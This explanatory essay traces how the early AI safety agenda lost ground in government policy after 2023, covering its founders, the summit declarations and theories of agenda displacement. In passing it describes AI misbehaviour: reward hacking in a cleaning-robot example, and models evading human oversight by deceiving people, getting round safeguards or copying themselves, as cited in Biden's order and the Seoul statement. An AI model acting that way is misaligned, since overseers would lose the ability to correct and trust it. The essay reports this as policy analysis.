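# How mainstream politics and money affect the early AI safety agenda

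## What did early AI safety advocates want, and what would displacement mean?

AI safety is research and advocacy aimed at preventing artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, especially harm its builders didn't intend. From about 2000 to 2022, the people working on it were mostly a small group of philosophers, programmers, machine-learning researchers and donors. After ChatGPT was released in November 2022, governments, investors, lobbyists and armed forces became involved. They had far more money than the early group, and their own interests in economic growth, military strength and national rivalry. Safety was the main topic when governments met at Bletchley Park in 2023, but it lost ground over the next two years and returned in 2026 in a different form. Observers disagree about whether the newcomers pushed aside the early advocates' aims, reshaped them, or gave them influence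 they would never otherwise have had.

The early AI safety agenda was to prevent catastrophes from advanced AI through research, caution and international cooperation. Its advocates most feared loss of control, where people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system.

### The first circle

In 2000, Eliezer Yudkowsky, with Brian and Sabine Atkins, founded the oldest organisation in the circle, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. According to the institute, which was renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013, Yudkowsky realised within about three years that getting such an AI to share human values would be a problem in itself. The institute then moved most of its research to this problem, which researchers now call alignment.

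The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) argued in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that a programmer's mistake in creating a superintelligence could be disastrous and permanent. He defined a superintelligence as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field. Its designers would choose its top goal, and it might well be powerful enough to thwart anyone who later tried to change that goal. Bostrom's example was a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips, and which turns first the earth and then parts of space into paperclip factories. He also feared a superintelligence that faithfully served only its creators or whoever had commissioned it. He did not want to halt development, however, because somebody would probably build a superintelligence eventually, and it could protect people from other dangers, such as weapons made with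 nanotechnology. He thought the overall risk would be lowest if developers built it "with great care, as soon as possible".

In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2010), Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues wanted theorists to design AI that keeps stable, benevolent goals while it rewrites its own code. They also wanted international cooperation to prevent an arms race, since the winner might be whoever gave up the most safety for speed. They doubted that states could enforce a treaty restricting AI, because AI's benefits and competitive advantages would be too tempting.

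These bodies were tiny. Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute opened at Oxford in 2005 and in its first years had three salaried researchers besides the director, according to Sandberg (2024) in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*. AI became a main focus only around 2011. Bostrom's 2014 bestseller, *Superintelligence*, then brought the argument to a wider public and discussed rivalry at more length. According to *Superintelligence 28*, a reading group's notes on one chapter, Bostrom argued that if several projects are close to powerful AI and the first to succeed will gain a great deal, all of them may sacrifice safety for a better chance of winning. He proposed early collaboration under a "common good principle", which holds that developers should build superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity. Goertzel (2015), in a critical essay also titled *Superintelligence*, took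 Bostrom to favour heavy regulation, and perhaps the restriction of advanced work to a few government-approved researchers.

The circle met the AI industry in Puerto Rico in January 2015, at a private conference of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with threats to human survival. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, paid for it, as Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015) notes in *The Future of Artificial Intelligence*. The open letter that followed, the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, drew more than 8,000 signatures. Yudkowsky and Bostrom signed, as did Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, Yann LeCun of Facebook, Elon Musk and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. They recommended more research on making AI do what people want. Such a broad group probably signed partly because the letter did not require anyone to slow down. Musk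 gave $10 million for research grants the same month, according to Stop Killer Robots, a campaign against autonomous weapons.

A second conference, at Asilomar in California in January 2017, produced something closer to a programme. The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) lists 23 points, including calls for developers to cooperate so that nobody cuts corners on safety and for research funding to accompany investment in AI. The last point repeats Bostrom's common good principle almost word for word and adds a political clause: superintelligence should benefit all humanity "rather than one state or organization".

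Large-scale philanthropy arrived in between, when Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving, made AI risk a priority in 2016. It had close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where money and effort do the most good. Karnofsky, in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, estimated at least a 10% chance that AI as consequential as the industrial revolution would arrive within 20 years. He named two dangers that could reach global catastrophe: misuse by tyrants or terrorists, and accidents in which a capable system pursues the wrong goal. Most of the 25 researchers he and his colleagues had interviewed had not spent much time on such questions, and he mainly wanted more technically trained people to do so. He wrote that regulation at that point "would probably be unhelpful or even counterproductive", and he worried that publicity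 about the risks would lead to it. His colleague Dewey (2017), in *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, separated the risk that AI systems fail to do what people want from "strategic" risks, which come from how influential actors respond to advanced AI, so the group was thinking about power politics well before politicians got involved.

Researchers inside the laboratories took a more practical approach. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), written by researchers at Google Brain, OpenAI and two universities, defines accidents as unintended and harmful behaviour that emerges from poor design. It illustrates five research problems with an office-cleaning robot. The robot might knock over a vase because it cleans faster that way (negative side effects), or switch off its vision so that it finds no mess (reward hacking). Its owners cannot check every item it throws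 away (scalable oversight). It should not experiment with a wet mop in an electrical socket (safe exploration), and habits it learned in an office may be dangerous in a factory (distributional shift). The paper describes talk of superintelligence as unnecessary for this work and sometimes a hindrance to precision.

OpenAI, founded in 2015, tied safety to its own conduct. Its filings for 2016 and 2017 describe a goal of benefiting humanity "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" (Fortune, 2026). In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if a safety-conscious project came close to building human-level AI first, it would stop competing and help that project. It also said there that safety advocacy alone would be insufficient and that it had to be at the cutting edge of capabilities. The aim of staying at the cutting edge can easily conflict with the promise to stop competing.

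None of these early texts contains a demand to halt AI development. MIRI now demands a halt, which it calls the only reasonable response to the danger of extinction.

### The second circle

Other researchers had been studying how existing AI systems affected people, including through biased decisions in hiring or policing, surveillance and the treatment of workers. This field, usually called AI ethics, grew up in the same years and had its own conferences and organizations, such as the AI Now Institute, which *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) dates to November 2017. Its members asked whose interests a system serves and who is responsible for the damage it does. Karnofsky had considered one of their subjects, job losses from automation, and gave it lower priority because the losses would probably come gradually, do less extreme damage and attract other funders.

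AI safety and AI ethics researchers seldom worked together. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) sorted 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 by their vocabulary. Of these, 2,874 were purely on safety, 2,959 were purely on ethics and only 609 mixed the two. Among authors with at least two papers, 83% of co-authorship links joined people in the same category. The count leaves out preprints and depends on the choice of keywords, but these limits are unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

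Some members of the ethics circle argued that focusing on unlikely future catastrophes takes talent, money and attention from people whom AI already harms, which Roytburg and Miller call the distraction argument. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) summarises other critics' complaints that the safety circle's ties to effective altruism made it ideologically uniform and shut out other voices. *Whose Safety?* (2026) adds that companies wrote their safety frameworks internally, without democratic deliberation, and that those frameworks then influence which research gets funded. The safety agenda was therefore one of several early agendas, and asking whether it lost its place does not assume that it deserved that place.

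### Safety and security

Much of the later dispute concerns the difference between the English words "safety" and "security". Safety covers harm in general, including harm from a faulty machine that nobody meant to misuse, while security usually implies an attacker. Chinese has one word, *ānquán*, for both, so a translator has to choose. Shortly after the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, responded with *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025). It compared worrying only about misuse to worrying about who is flying an aeroplane while ignoring the aeroplane's condition.

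The early agenda covered both Karnofsky's misuse risks, which have a culprit, and his accident risks, in which systems go wrong by themselves. An official who cares only about security can therefore take over the misuse half in good faith, and the accident half is the most likely to drop out.

### Mainstreaming, power politics and displacement

Mainstreaming is the spread of a subject from a small circle of specialists to governments, large firms, political parties and the general public. For AI, the turning point was ChatGPT, whose success set off a much wider discussion of extinction risk than any before it, according to MIRI. Power politics is bargaining and rivalry among states, parties and firms over advantage, as distinct from argument over what is safe, though the same speech often contains both. For example, a minister who opposes a testing law because it is useless is arguing about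 safety, while one who opposes it because a rival state has no such law is engaging in power politics.

Displacement happens when an early agenda loses its place in decisions. One way this can happen is crowding out, in which new money or attention for other aims leaves less for the early agenda than it would otherwise have had. For example, a graduate who would have studied how to supervise advanced AI might take a far better-paid job making a chatbot faster. Critics who make the distraction argument accuse the safety circle itself of crowding out other aims. General growth can also bring the early agenda more money, people or influence, which is called crowding in.

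Dilution keeps the name "AI safety" but extends it to other work. The Center for AI Policy observed in 2025 that some people had come to use the term for things like emotional harm, a highly partisan issue in the United States. A legislator who votes against "safety" in that sense may have no view on loss of control. Many in the ethics circle would see the same broadening as an overdue correction.

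Co-option is when a powerful body takes on the agenda's people or language and uses them for its own ends. An army might hire a team that tests models for dangerous behaviour and have it look for weaknesses in an enemy's systems. A company can co-opt the language alone. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo, 2026) discusses "ethics-washing", in which a company uses ethical language to protect its reputation while product schedules and partnerships determine what it does.

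### Four measures

There are four ways to measure how an agenda is faring. Absolute resources are the money and people devoted to it. Share of resources is the fraction of the whole field's money and people that it receives. Place on official agendas is its rank among the priorities that governments, firms and international meetings publish. Effect on decisions is what people do differently because of it, such as postponing a release or amending a law.

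The following figures are invented. In them the safety budget grows tenfold while spending on the whole field grows a hundredfold.

| | Before mainstreaming | Peak of attention | Ten years on | Ten years on, had mainstreaming never happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety budget | $10 million | $50 million | $100 million | $20 million |
| Whole field's budget | $1 billion | $20 billion | $100 billion | $4 billion |
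| Safety's share | 1% | 0.25% | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| Government meetings a year on loss of control | 0 | 10 | 4 | 1 |
| Releases a year delayed on safety grounds | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The top row shows ten years of steady growth in safety spending, but safety's share has fallen by nine-tenths. Which measure matters more depends on how the problem grows. If alignment is a fixed list of puzzles, the total matters more, because a hundred million dollars buys ten times as much progress as ten million did. If every more capable model brings new hazards, safety work has to keep pace with the field, and share matters more. The early advocates leaned towards the second view. The Asilomar signatories wanted efforts against AI's risks to be "commensurate with their expected impact", and OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* said that the ratio of safety progress to capability progress had to rise.

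Official agendas are the easiest measure to read, but also the easiest to inflate. Wilfley and colleagues counted "safe" and its variants 13 times in OpenAI's web articles of 2016 and 687 times in those of 2024. These totals are not adjusted for how much the company published, and they are weak evidence of what it did. Documents can also change without any visible decision. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) left out the charter's promise to stop competing with a safer project. He wrote instead that OpenAI expected periods when it would need to work with governments and other developers to solve serious safety problems before going further. Only a halted training run or a postponed release would show whether either statement binds the company. Displacement concerns the agenda's place in decisions, so the fourth measure matters most, although it is the hardest to observe.

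### Compared with what?

The last column of the table gives the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without mainstreaming. Government meetings on loss of control fall from ten at the peak to four in the tenth year, and anyone who was there at the peak will remember that as a defeat. But without mainstreaming there would have been only one meeting in the tenth year. An agenda that has lost ground may still be better off than if nobody powerful had ever noticed it. The counterfactual also changes the verdict on money. Safety's share is 0.1%, when it would have been 0.5%, but its budget is five times larger than it would have been, so the newcomers increased safety's funding in dollars.

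Analysts can't observe that column for the real world, so they have to estimate it from earlier trends, the histories of other technologies, and cases where they can trace a cause. The Future of Humanity Institute, a pioneer in the field, closed in April 2024, at the height of public interest in AI. In its closing statement, quoted by 404 Media in *Institute That Pioneered AI Existential Risk Research Shuts Down*, the institute blamed its host faculty at Oxford, which had frozen its fundraising and hiring from 2020, two years before ChatGPT. A simple before-and-after comparison could therefore mislead by suggesting that the institute lost out to bigger players. The closure also need not mean that its agenda has gone, because its staff had hoped, according to Sandberg, to hand topics over to others as those topics matured.

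The starting point needs the same care, because advocates' positions have changed. In 2003 Bostrom wanted superintelligence developed soon, though carefully, while MIRI now wants development stopped. If a safety law fails in a legislature, that is a clear setback for what MIRI wants today. The same vote shows very little about whether Karnofsky's 2016 position has lost ground, because that position concerned the much weaker systems of that year.

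## How did safety lose its lead in government AI policy after 2023?

In March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Prominent AI researchers signed it, but no leading lab stopped. Governments were more receptive to the milder parts of the early agenda. By early November, the United States and Britain had both endorsed testing, safety research and international cooperation, and had backed official texts that mentioned loss of control of AI.

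### The high point

President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. The order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), lists eight principles, the first of which is that AI must be safe and secure. Biden wanted standardised tests to find and reduce risks before anyone used a system. The order's definition of the most worrying models gives three examples of what they might do: help non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automate powerful cyberattacks, or evade human control through deception. Developers had to share safety results with the government, as *AI Safety* (2024) notes. Other principles covered workers' rights, discrimination and privacy, so the order also addressed concerns of the AI ethics circle.

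Two days later Rishi Sunak, then British prime minister, opened the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration, as did the European Union. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional", and attributed part of the danger to problems of control and alignment. It was not binding. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *The Bletchley Declaration on AI Safety* was pleased that so many important countries had signed and hoped for agreements "with teeth" later.

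Rivalry was already visible at the Bletchley summit. According to *Ethics and Responsible AI Deployment* (2023), some British officials had hoped other countries would help Britain's AI task force become a tester of new models from around the world. Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, instead announced a separate American institute at the summit. Six weeks later, ministers from 29 countries met in New Delhi under the Global Partnership on AI, an older intergovernmental body. *AI Safety* found that their declaration favoured innovation more than Bletchley's did and implied a willingness to give up some safety for it.

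### Seoul: a wider theme and firmer promises

Safety's decline was not yet clear at the second summit, in Seoul in May 2024. The leaders of ten countries and the EU put innovation and inclusivity beside safety as "interrelated goals", but the next day ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a longer statement that was more precise about loss of control than anything from Bletchley. In that statement, which the Australian government reprinted in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), the ministers recognised that severe risks could come from a model's ability or tendency to evade human oversight, whether by deceiving people, getting round safeguards, or copying and adapting itself without permission. They also planned to work out the thresholds at which such risks would become severe, and hoped to have proposals before the next summit, in France.

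Companies including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese firm Zhipu AI also agreed to adopt safety frameworks for their frontier models, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), although the Chinese government did not sign the Seoul Declaration. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) counts sixteen companies that promised to publish their policies before the Paris summit. It describes agreement among states on risk thresholds as a key next step, but states did not reach such an agreement there.

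### The turn of 2025

Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office, as the legal database CounselStack records in *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*. Three days later he issued his own order, which made it US policy "to sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" (Federal Register, 2025). Trump told officials to review all government actions under Biden's order, to suspend, revise or rescind any that hindered the new policy, and to write an action plan within 180 days. Of all the changes in this period, the revocation most clearly affected decisions as well as rhetoric, because Biden's order, unlike the summit declarations, had placed a duty on developers.

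The Paris summit opened three weeks later as the AI Action Summit. US Vice President JD Vance told delegates that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry as it was taking off (Roll Call transcript, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, 2025). He also said this did not mean that all safety concerns "go out the window" (The Daily Signal, *Vance Outlines Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*, 2025).

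About 60 countries, including China, signed the Paris statement on open, inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused. The British government told the BBC, in *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, that the text was unclear on global governance and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security". This was a complaint that the statement did too little about security, though people often cite the two refusals together as a rejection of safety. A minister, Baroness Twycross (2025), repeated the British reason in a letter to a fellow peer that July. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, was unconvinced, and told the BBC that it was hard to see what in the statement the government disagreed with. The American government declined to give a reason, according to the Law Gazette,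 a British legal magazine. Downing Street denied that it had followed Washington, but UKAI, a trade body, welcomed the refusal partly because it allowed Britain to keep open the possibility of working closely with the Americans.

Some people who cared about AI's harms were glad the theme changed. In *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance*, Tasioulas, Cofone and Green, of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, called the Paris declaration a welcome move away from rhetoric about existential threats.

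The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* on 23 July 2025. In the foreword, Trump calls "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" a national security imperative. The plan's opening lines, excerpted in CNAS's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), compare AI development to the space race. Its three pillars are innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security, according to Ford's *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025). Yet the plan kept some of the early agenda's research. *2025 AI Action Plan*, a summary by the AI law and policy database AGORA, lists interpretability (the study of how models work inside), evaluations and biosecurity among the plan's priorities.

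### Delhi, and what the words show

The fourth summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, was the first in the Global South (Nolan, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, 2026). Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* describes it as more of a trade show than a policy conference. The summit's declaration (Embassy of India in Belgrade, *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi*, 2026) is about affordable computing, skills, energy efficiency and the spread of useful applications. It does not contain the words "risk" or "safety", as the Center for European Policy Analysis, a think tank, pointed out in *AI Summitry*.

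The table compares the texts that both the American and British governments signed. The counts include related forms such as "risk-based" and "accessible".

| Text | Signatories | "Risk" | "Safety" | "Access" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | 18 | 12 | 1 |
| Seoul leaders, May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | 4 | 8 | 0 |
| Seoul ministers, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | 22 | 21 | 3 |
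| New Delhi, February 2026 | 87 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund | 0 | 0 | 8 |

Counts like these are crude. One of the Seoul ministers' 21 uses of "safety" is in "social safety nets", and the leaders' declaration is much shorter than the Bletchley text. The ministers' statement of May 2024 contains the most detailed passage on loss of control in the series, yet a count of the leaders' words alone would date the decline to that month. The two zeros for Delhi are harder to attribute to length, because that declaration is longer than the Seoul leaders' one. Its section on "secure and trusted AI" recommends voluntary measures led by industry, and "voluntary" appears ten times in the whole text. Growth was a theme from the start. The Bletchley declaration opens with AI's "enormous global opportunities" and endorses regulation that favours innovation, but the emphasis on safety that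 accompanied this disappeared over the next two years.

### The European course

The European Commission proposed its AI Act in 2021, before ChatGPT, and designed it to sort uses of AI by risk. Legislators later added duties for general-purpose models, and the Act came into force in August 2024. In 2022 the Commission had also proposed a liability directive to make it easier for people to sue over harm from AI.

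The Commission abandoned that directive in February 2025. Henna Virkkunen, who oversees EU digital policy, said the aim was to cut red tape and boost competition and denied giving in to Vance, according to Tech Brew's *Governments are backing off AI safety concerns*. The Commission included the withdrawal in its 2025 work programme, which it adopted on the day Vance spoke, so the speech itself is very unlikely to have caused the decision. Expected American pressure may still have influenced it.

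At the Paris summit, President Emmanuel Macron defended the need for rules but promised that Europe would "simplify" them and "resynchronize with the rest of the world", as DFRLab's *AI Summit emphasizes innovation and competition over trust and safety* (2025) reports. European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen announced €50 billion of public money for AI, on top of €150 billion that companies said they would invest.

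The simplification came through the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026. It postpones the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026). The original dates were in August 2026 and August 2027, so companies gained sixteen months and a year, respectively. The amendment also bans apps that make fake nude images of people.

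The Act's "high-risk" category mostly covers uses such as hiring, education and credit, and AI built into regulated products. These are closer to the concerns of the AI ethics circle than to loss of control. The Act's separate duties for makers of general-purpose models, which include the frontier models that the early advocates worried about, began to apply in August 2025. The Omnibus is good evidence that European governments now give more weight to competitiveness, but weaker evidence that they have turned against the early safety agenda in particular.

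### Which explanation fits the dates?

Jess Whittlestone, an adviser at a British think tank, lists changes of government, other urgent priorities and a stronger sense of competition as possible causes in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*. Changes of government explain the American texts well, since it is hard to imagine Biden's order being revoked on 20 January 2025 without a new president. They explain less elsewhere. Macron and von der Leyen were in office at the time of Bletchley and were still there when Europe changed its emphasis. France chose its new theme while the safety-minded governments were still in power. The name "AI Action Summit" appears in the Seoul leaders' declaration of May 2024, before Sunak lost office and almost six months before Trump's election. Policy can also change under the same government, as it did when the Trump administration went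 back to testing models before release in 2026, on national security grounds.

The economist Tyler Cowen announced the AI safety movement's decline earlier than most. In a May 2024 post on his blog Marginal Revolution, *The death of the AI safety movement?*, he argued that it had probably peaked with the pause letter of March 2023. His main evidence was a policy document from a working group led by Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, which proposed a lot of federal support for AI research and stressed keeping America's lead. Cowen believed lawmakers had considered the risks and would rather have American AI than face Chinese AI with no American counterweight. He thought China's secrecy early in the Covid pandemic had helped persuade them, and that competition among the big AI companies was pushing in the same direction.

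Cowen's date is too early if he meant official influence, because Biden's order, Bletchley and both safety institutes came after the pause letter, and the Seoul ministers signed their statement in the same month as his column. The date better fits the demand to stop development, which no major government took up. His point about American leadership holds up, because Schumer, a Democrat, was writing before Trump's victory and before DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, alarmed American politicians with a cheap and capable model in January 2025. Even Biden's order says that the speed of AI progress "compels the United States to lead". But Washington pursued leadership and safety together for more than a year, so wanting to lead cannot by itself explain why it later dropped the safety requirements.

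In *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This*, written after the Paris summit, Leicht argues that safety advocates first won influence because politicians in 2023 knew they did not understand AI and wanted someone to explain it. Independent experts did so and added their own warnings and proposals. Leicht's best example is Sunak, who met prominent safety advocates repeatedly. By 2025 this method had stopped working, partly because politicians knew more about AI, and thought they knew even more than they did, so they no longer needed a briefing. The experts had also taken sides in public fights over regulation, and an aide could find out which side with one search.

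After that, safety advocates needed ordinary political support, and Leicht thinks they had very little. Voters told pollsters they supported safety rules but did not rank them among their priorities. Republicans associated the subject with Biden, while Democrats did not care enough to defend it. Another route was to pass modest measures quietly with votes from both parties, which American commentators call "Secret Congress". That works only for policies with small downsides, and Leicht argues that safety rules looked likely to cost a lot of money and set the US back in the race with China.

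Unlike the others, this account explains why there was so little resistance. Leicht observes that Democrats hardly responded to Vance's speech and made few efforts to protect the American safety institute. The account explains the timing less well. Politicians' familiarity with AI must have grown gradually, and the Seoul ministers were still accepting detailed expert language eighteen months after ChatGPT, but the American reversal then took one day. Leicht's argument is best read as an explanation of why safety policy was fragile enough for Trump's election to reverse it.

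Commercial pressure is the hardest explanation to test because it was present throughout. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (Pérez-Urbina, 2025) coded 14 texts by influential AI executives and investors from 2017 to 2025, and found that excessive faith in technology generally increased after ChatGPT, while the executives and investors also became more divided. The sample is small, and the study makes no claim about the texts' effect on governments. If the executives' enthusiasm grew from late 2022, it was also growing in 2023, when safety was strongest in government policy. Several of the same companies also signed the Seoul commitments. The commercial explanation fits Europe best, where officials openly gave competitiveness as their reason. CEPA puts Europe's share of the world's AI computing capacity below 5%, and reports that only a fifth of EU enterprises used AI in 2025. France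 had €109 billion in investment commitments going into the summit it hosted.

Safety also lost ground because the summits grew to include more countries, a change the other explanations leave out. Bletchley had 28 countries and Delhi had 87, many of them poor and most without a frontier AI company. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (2026), a study of African AI policies, found an almost universal emphasis on development. When African governments discussed safety, they mostly meant disinformation, privacy, bias, cybersecurity and lost jobs. A declaration that all these countries would sign was likely to be about access, even if no Bletchley signatory had changed its mind. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (2026), in an analysis that looks ahead to Paris, anticipated that a larger summit could dilute the agenda and recommended keeping advanced AI as the core focus, if necessary in a separate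 track. But the larger number of countries can't fully explain the change, because the United States, which had signed the Seoul passage on evading human oversight, had the influence to ask for one sentence on it in Delhi.

*Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (2026) concludes that these changes, including the renaming of the British and American safety institutes, had separate causes, but all moved policy away from checking models for catastrophic risks before release. An election led to the end of the American executive order, France and India chose new themes for their summits, and European policymakers loosened their rules because they worried about falling behind. The common element was a belief that AI would bring wealth and power to whoever moved fastest. The early safety advocates had done as much as anyone to convince politicians that AI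 would be that important.

### What survived

The most durable product of the Bletchley summit is a scientific assessment chaired by Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI. An interim version appeared at the Seoul summit. More than 90 experts contributed to the full *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which came out in January 2025, less than two weeks before the Paris summit. In the foreword, its British and French sponsors wrote that there would be "no adoption of this technology without safety". The report has outlasted the political attention that created it. A second edition came out in February 2026, just before the Delhi summit, but the summit's declaration does not mention the report.

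The summits continue, with Geneva hosting in 2027 and the United Arab Emirates due to follow in 2028, according to CEPA. The British government still says it intends to legislate on AI, though Twycross wrote of "AI security" where Sunak's ministers would have written "safety".

The early safety agenda kept the most influence in the European Union. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show they comply with the binding AI Act. Its safety chapter applies only to the most advanced models. Developers must assess four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Three of the four were in the definition in the executive order that Biden signed in October 2023 and Trump later revoked.

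## How can money and attention push out an early agenda?

An early agenda can lose influence over decisions without anyone refuting it. Long before ChatGPT, political scientists and sociologists described several ways this happens. Distinguishing them helps because a single event, such as Vance's speech in Paris, can fit several of them, and only other evidence can show which one occurred.

### A bigger fight

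Schattschneider (1957) argued in *Intensity, Visibility, Direction and Scope* that the outcome of a conflict depends heavily on who takes part. When a third person joins a fight between two others, the fight changes no matter what the newcomer does. People who are winning a private dispute therefore try to keep it private, while the losers appeal to public authority. Early safety advocates had good reason to want a wider conflict, because in private they could only ask AI companies to be careful, whereas a government could compel them.

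Newcomers bring conflicts of their own. In *The Displacement of Conflicts*, a chapter of *The Semi-Sovereign People*, Schattschneider (1960) compared the public to a circle that many lines could divide. Each line groups people differently. Since people can't organise along every line at once, the more intense conflicts push out the weaker ones. Schattschneider wrote: "What they want more becomes the enemy of what they want less." A faction's greatest danger is therefore a bigger and possibly irrelevant issue that draws away its supporters, rather than its declared opponents.

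In a hypothetical legislature of 100 members, 60 want compulsory tests for frontier models, and 70, including 35 of those 60, want their country to build such models before a rival does. If the members treat a testing bill as a question about safety, it passes 60 to 40. If its opponents persuade everyone to treat it as a question about beating the rival, it fails 70 to 30, although nobody has changed their mind about tests. The evidence for this mechanism would be legislators who still say they favour testing but vote against it and cite the rival as their reason.

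It would fail if the two questions began to divide people in the same way. For example, the 35 members could vote for tests with a clear conscience if they came to believe untested models were easy for the rival to sabotage. Schattschneider thought issues did best when they could be linked to other issues that divided people along similar lines. He also warned that a defeated minority that keeps fighting over the old division may become permanently isolated.

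Specialists also lose control of an issue when the conflict over it widens. *The Politics of Disequilibrium* (Baumgartner and Jones, 1991), the proposal for their 1993 book *Agendas and Instability in American Politics*, set out to follow eight issues through the twentieth century, including nuclear power, pesticides and smoking. They found long periods of slow change and short bursts of rapid change. During the slow periods, a "policy monopoly", a small group of interested firms and friendly officials, controlled each issue with the help of a favourable public image. When that image changed and opponents took the issue to other institutions, the monopoly could collapse. For example, Americans expected nuclear electricity to be almost free in 1955, but twenty years later they thought of nuclear power as dangerous and somehow devious.

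The comparison with AI safety is loose, because these monopolists were industries with allies in government, and the safety circle never had comparable power. In 2023 it had at most a near-monopoly on explaining advanced AI to politicians, which Leicht describes it losing. That is much easier to lose than an industry's control over a regulator. AI companies may be a better match for the earlier monopolists. Baumgartner and Jones observed that powerful interests build their most durable arrangements while the public is enthusiastic about a new technology. If AI follows this pattern, rules and institutions created during the enthusiasm of 2024 and 2025 could outlast it by decades.

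### Scarce attention

An issue can also lose its place because nobody has time for it. The sociologists Hilgartner and Bosk (1988), in *The Rise and Fall of Social Problems*, treated public attention as a scarce resource. Newspapers, parliamentary committees and other public arenas each have a "carrying capacity", a limit on how many problems they can deal with at a time. Problems compete for these places and need sustained drama to keep them. Attention in one arena can also bring attention in others, since a problem that reaches the newspapers is more likely to get a committee hearing, which produces more newspaper stories.

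The blog post *Celebrity status* quotes a passage by Geels and Penna that describes three levels of public attention to problems. A few problems get celebrity status, professionals and activists keep a larger number alive with some public attention, and most remain at the margins. AI safety moved from near the bottom to the top within months of ChatGPT's release, but most problems that reach the top don't stay there.

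If topics compete for attention, coverage of one should fall as coverage of another rises. Suppose a newspaper prints 20 articles on AI a week. If articles on investment rise from 5 to 15 while those on catastrophic risk fall from 10 to 2, coverage of investment has probably displaced coverage of risk. If the paper instead expands its AI coverage to 60 articles and those on risk rise from 10 to 12, risk gets more coverage even though its share falls from 50% to 20%. If articles on risk disappear and nothing replaces them, a better explanation may be the issue-attention cycle, in which the public tires of a problem after its initial alarm.

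The mechanism depends on capacity staying roughly fixed, but in the media it often doesn't. In *The e-Rise and Fall of Social Problems*, Maratea applied the model to blogs and found that they offered more capacity than traditional arenas. A podcast on loss of control doesn't take space from one on data centres. A cabinet meeting can't expand like this, so competition for attention should be much tougher among officials than online.

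### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

The best-known use of this idea in AI politics is the ethics circle's distraction argument, which holds that the early safety agenda pushes out other concerns. A 2023 editorial in *Nature*, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, said that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". Britain's House of Lords did not rule out a catastrophe, but according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, it called apocalyptic concerns exaggerated and warned that they must not distract policymakers from nearer dangers such as cyberattacks, terrorist content and disinformation.

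One scholar interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* suggested that extinction might win such a competition because books by Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark contain wonderful stories, which make the subject easy to talk about whether or not the greatest risk lies there. This fits Hilgartner and Bosk's model, in which drama is important.

Other researchers deny that the two concerns have to compete. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the social and political harms of present systems could worsen other threats to humanity's survival, so reducing those harms would also reduce those threats. That is a good reason for the two groups to cooperate, but it doesn't remove competition for money, because a funder who accepts the argument may still have only one grant to give.

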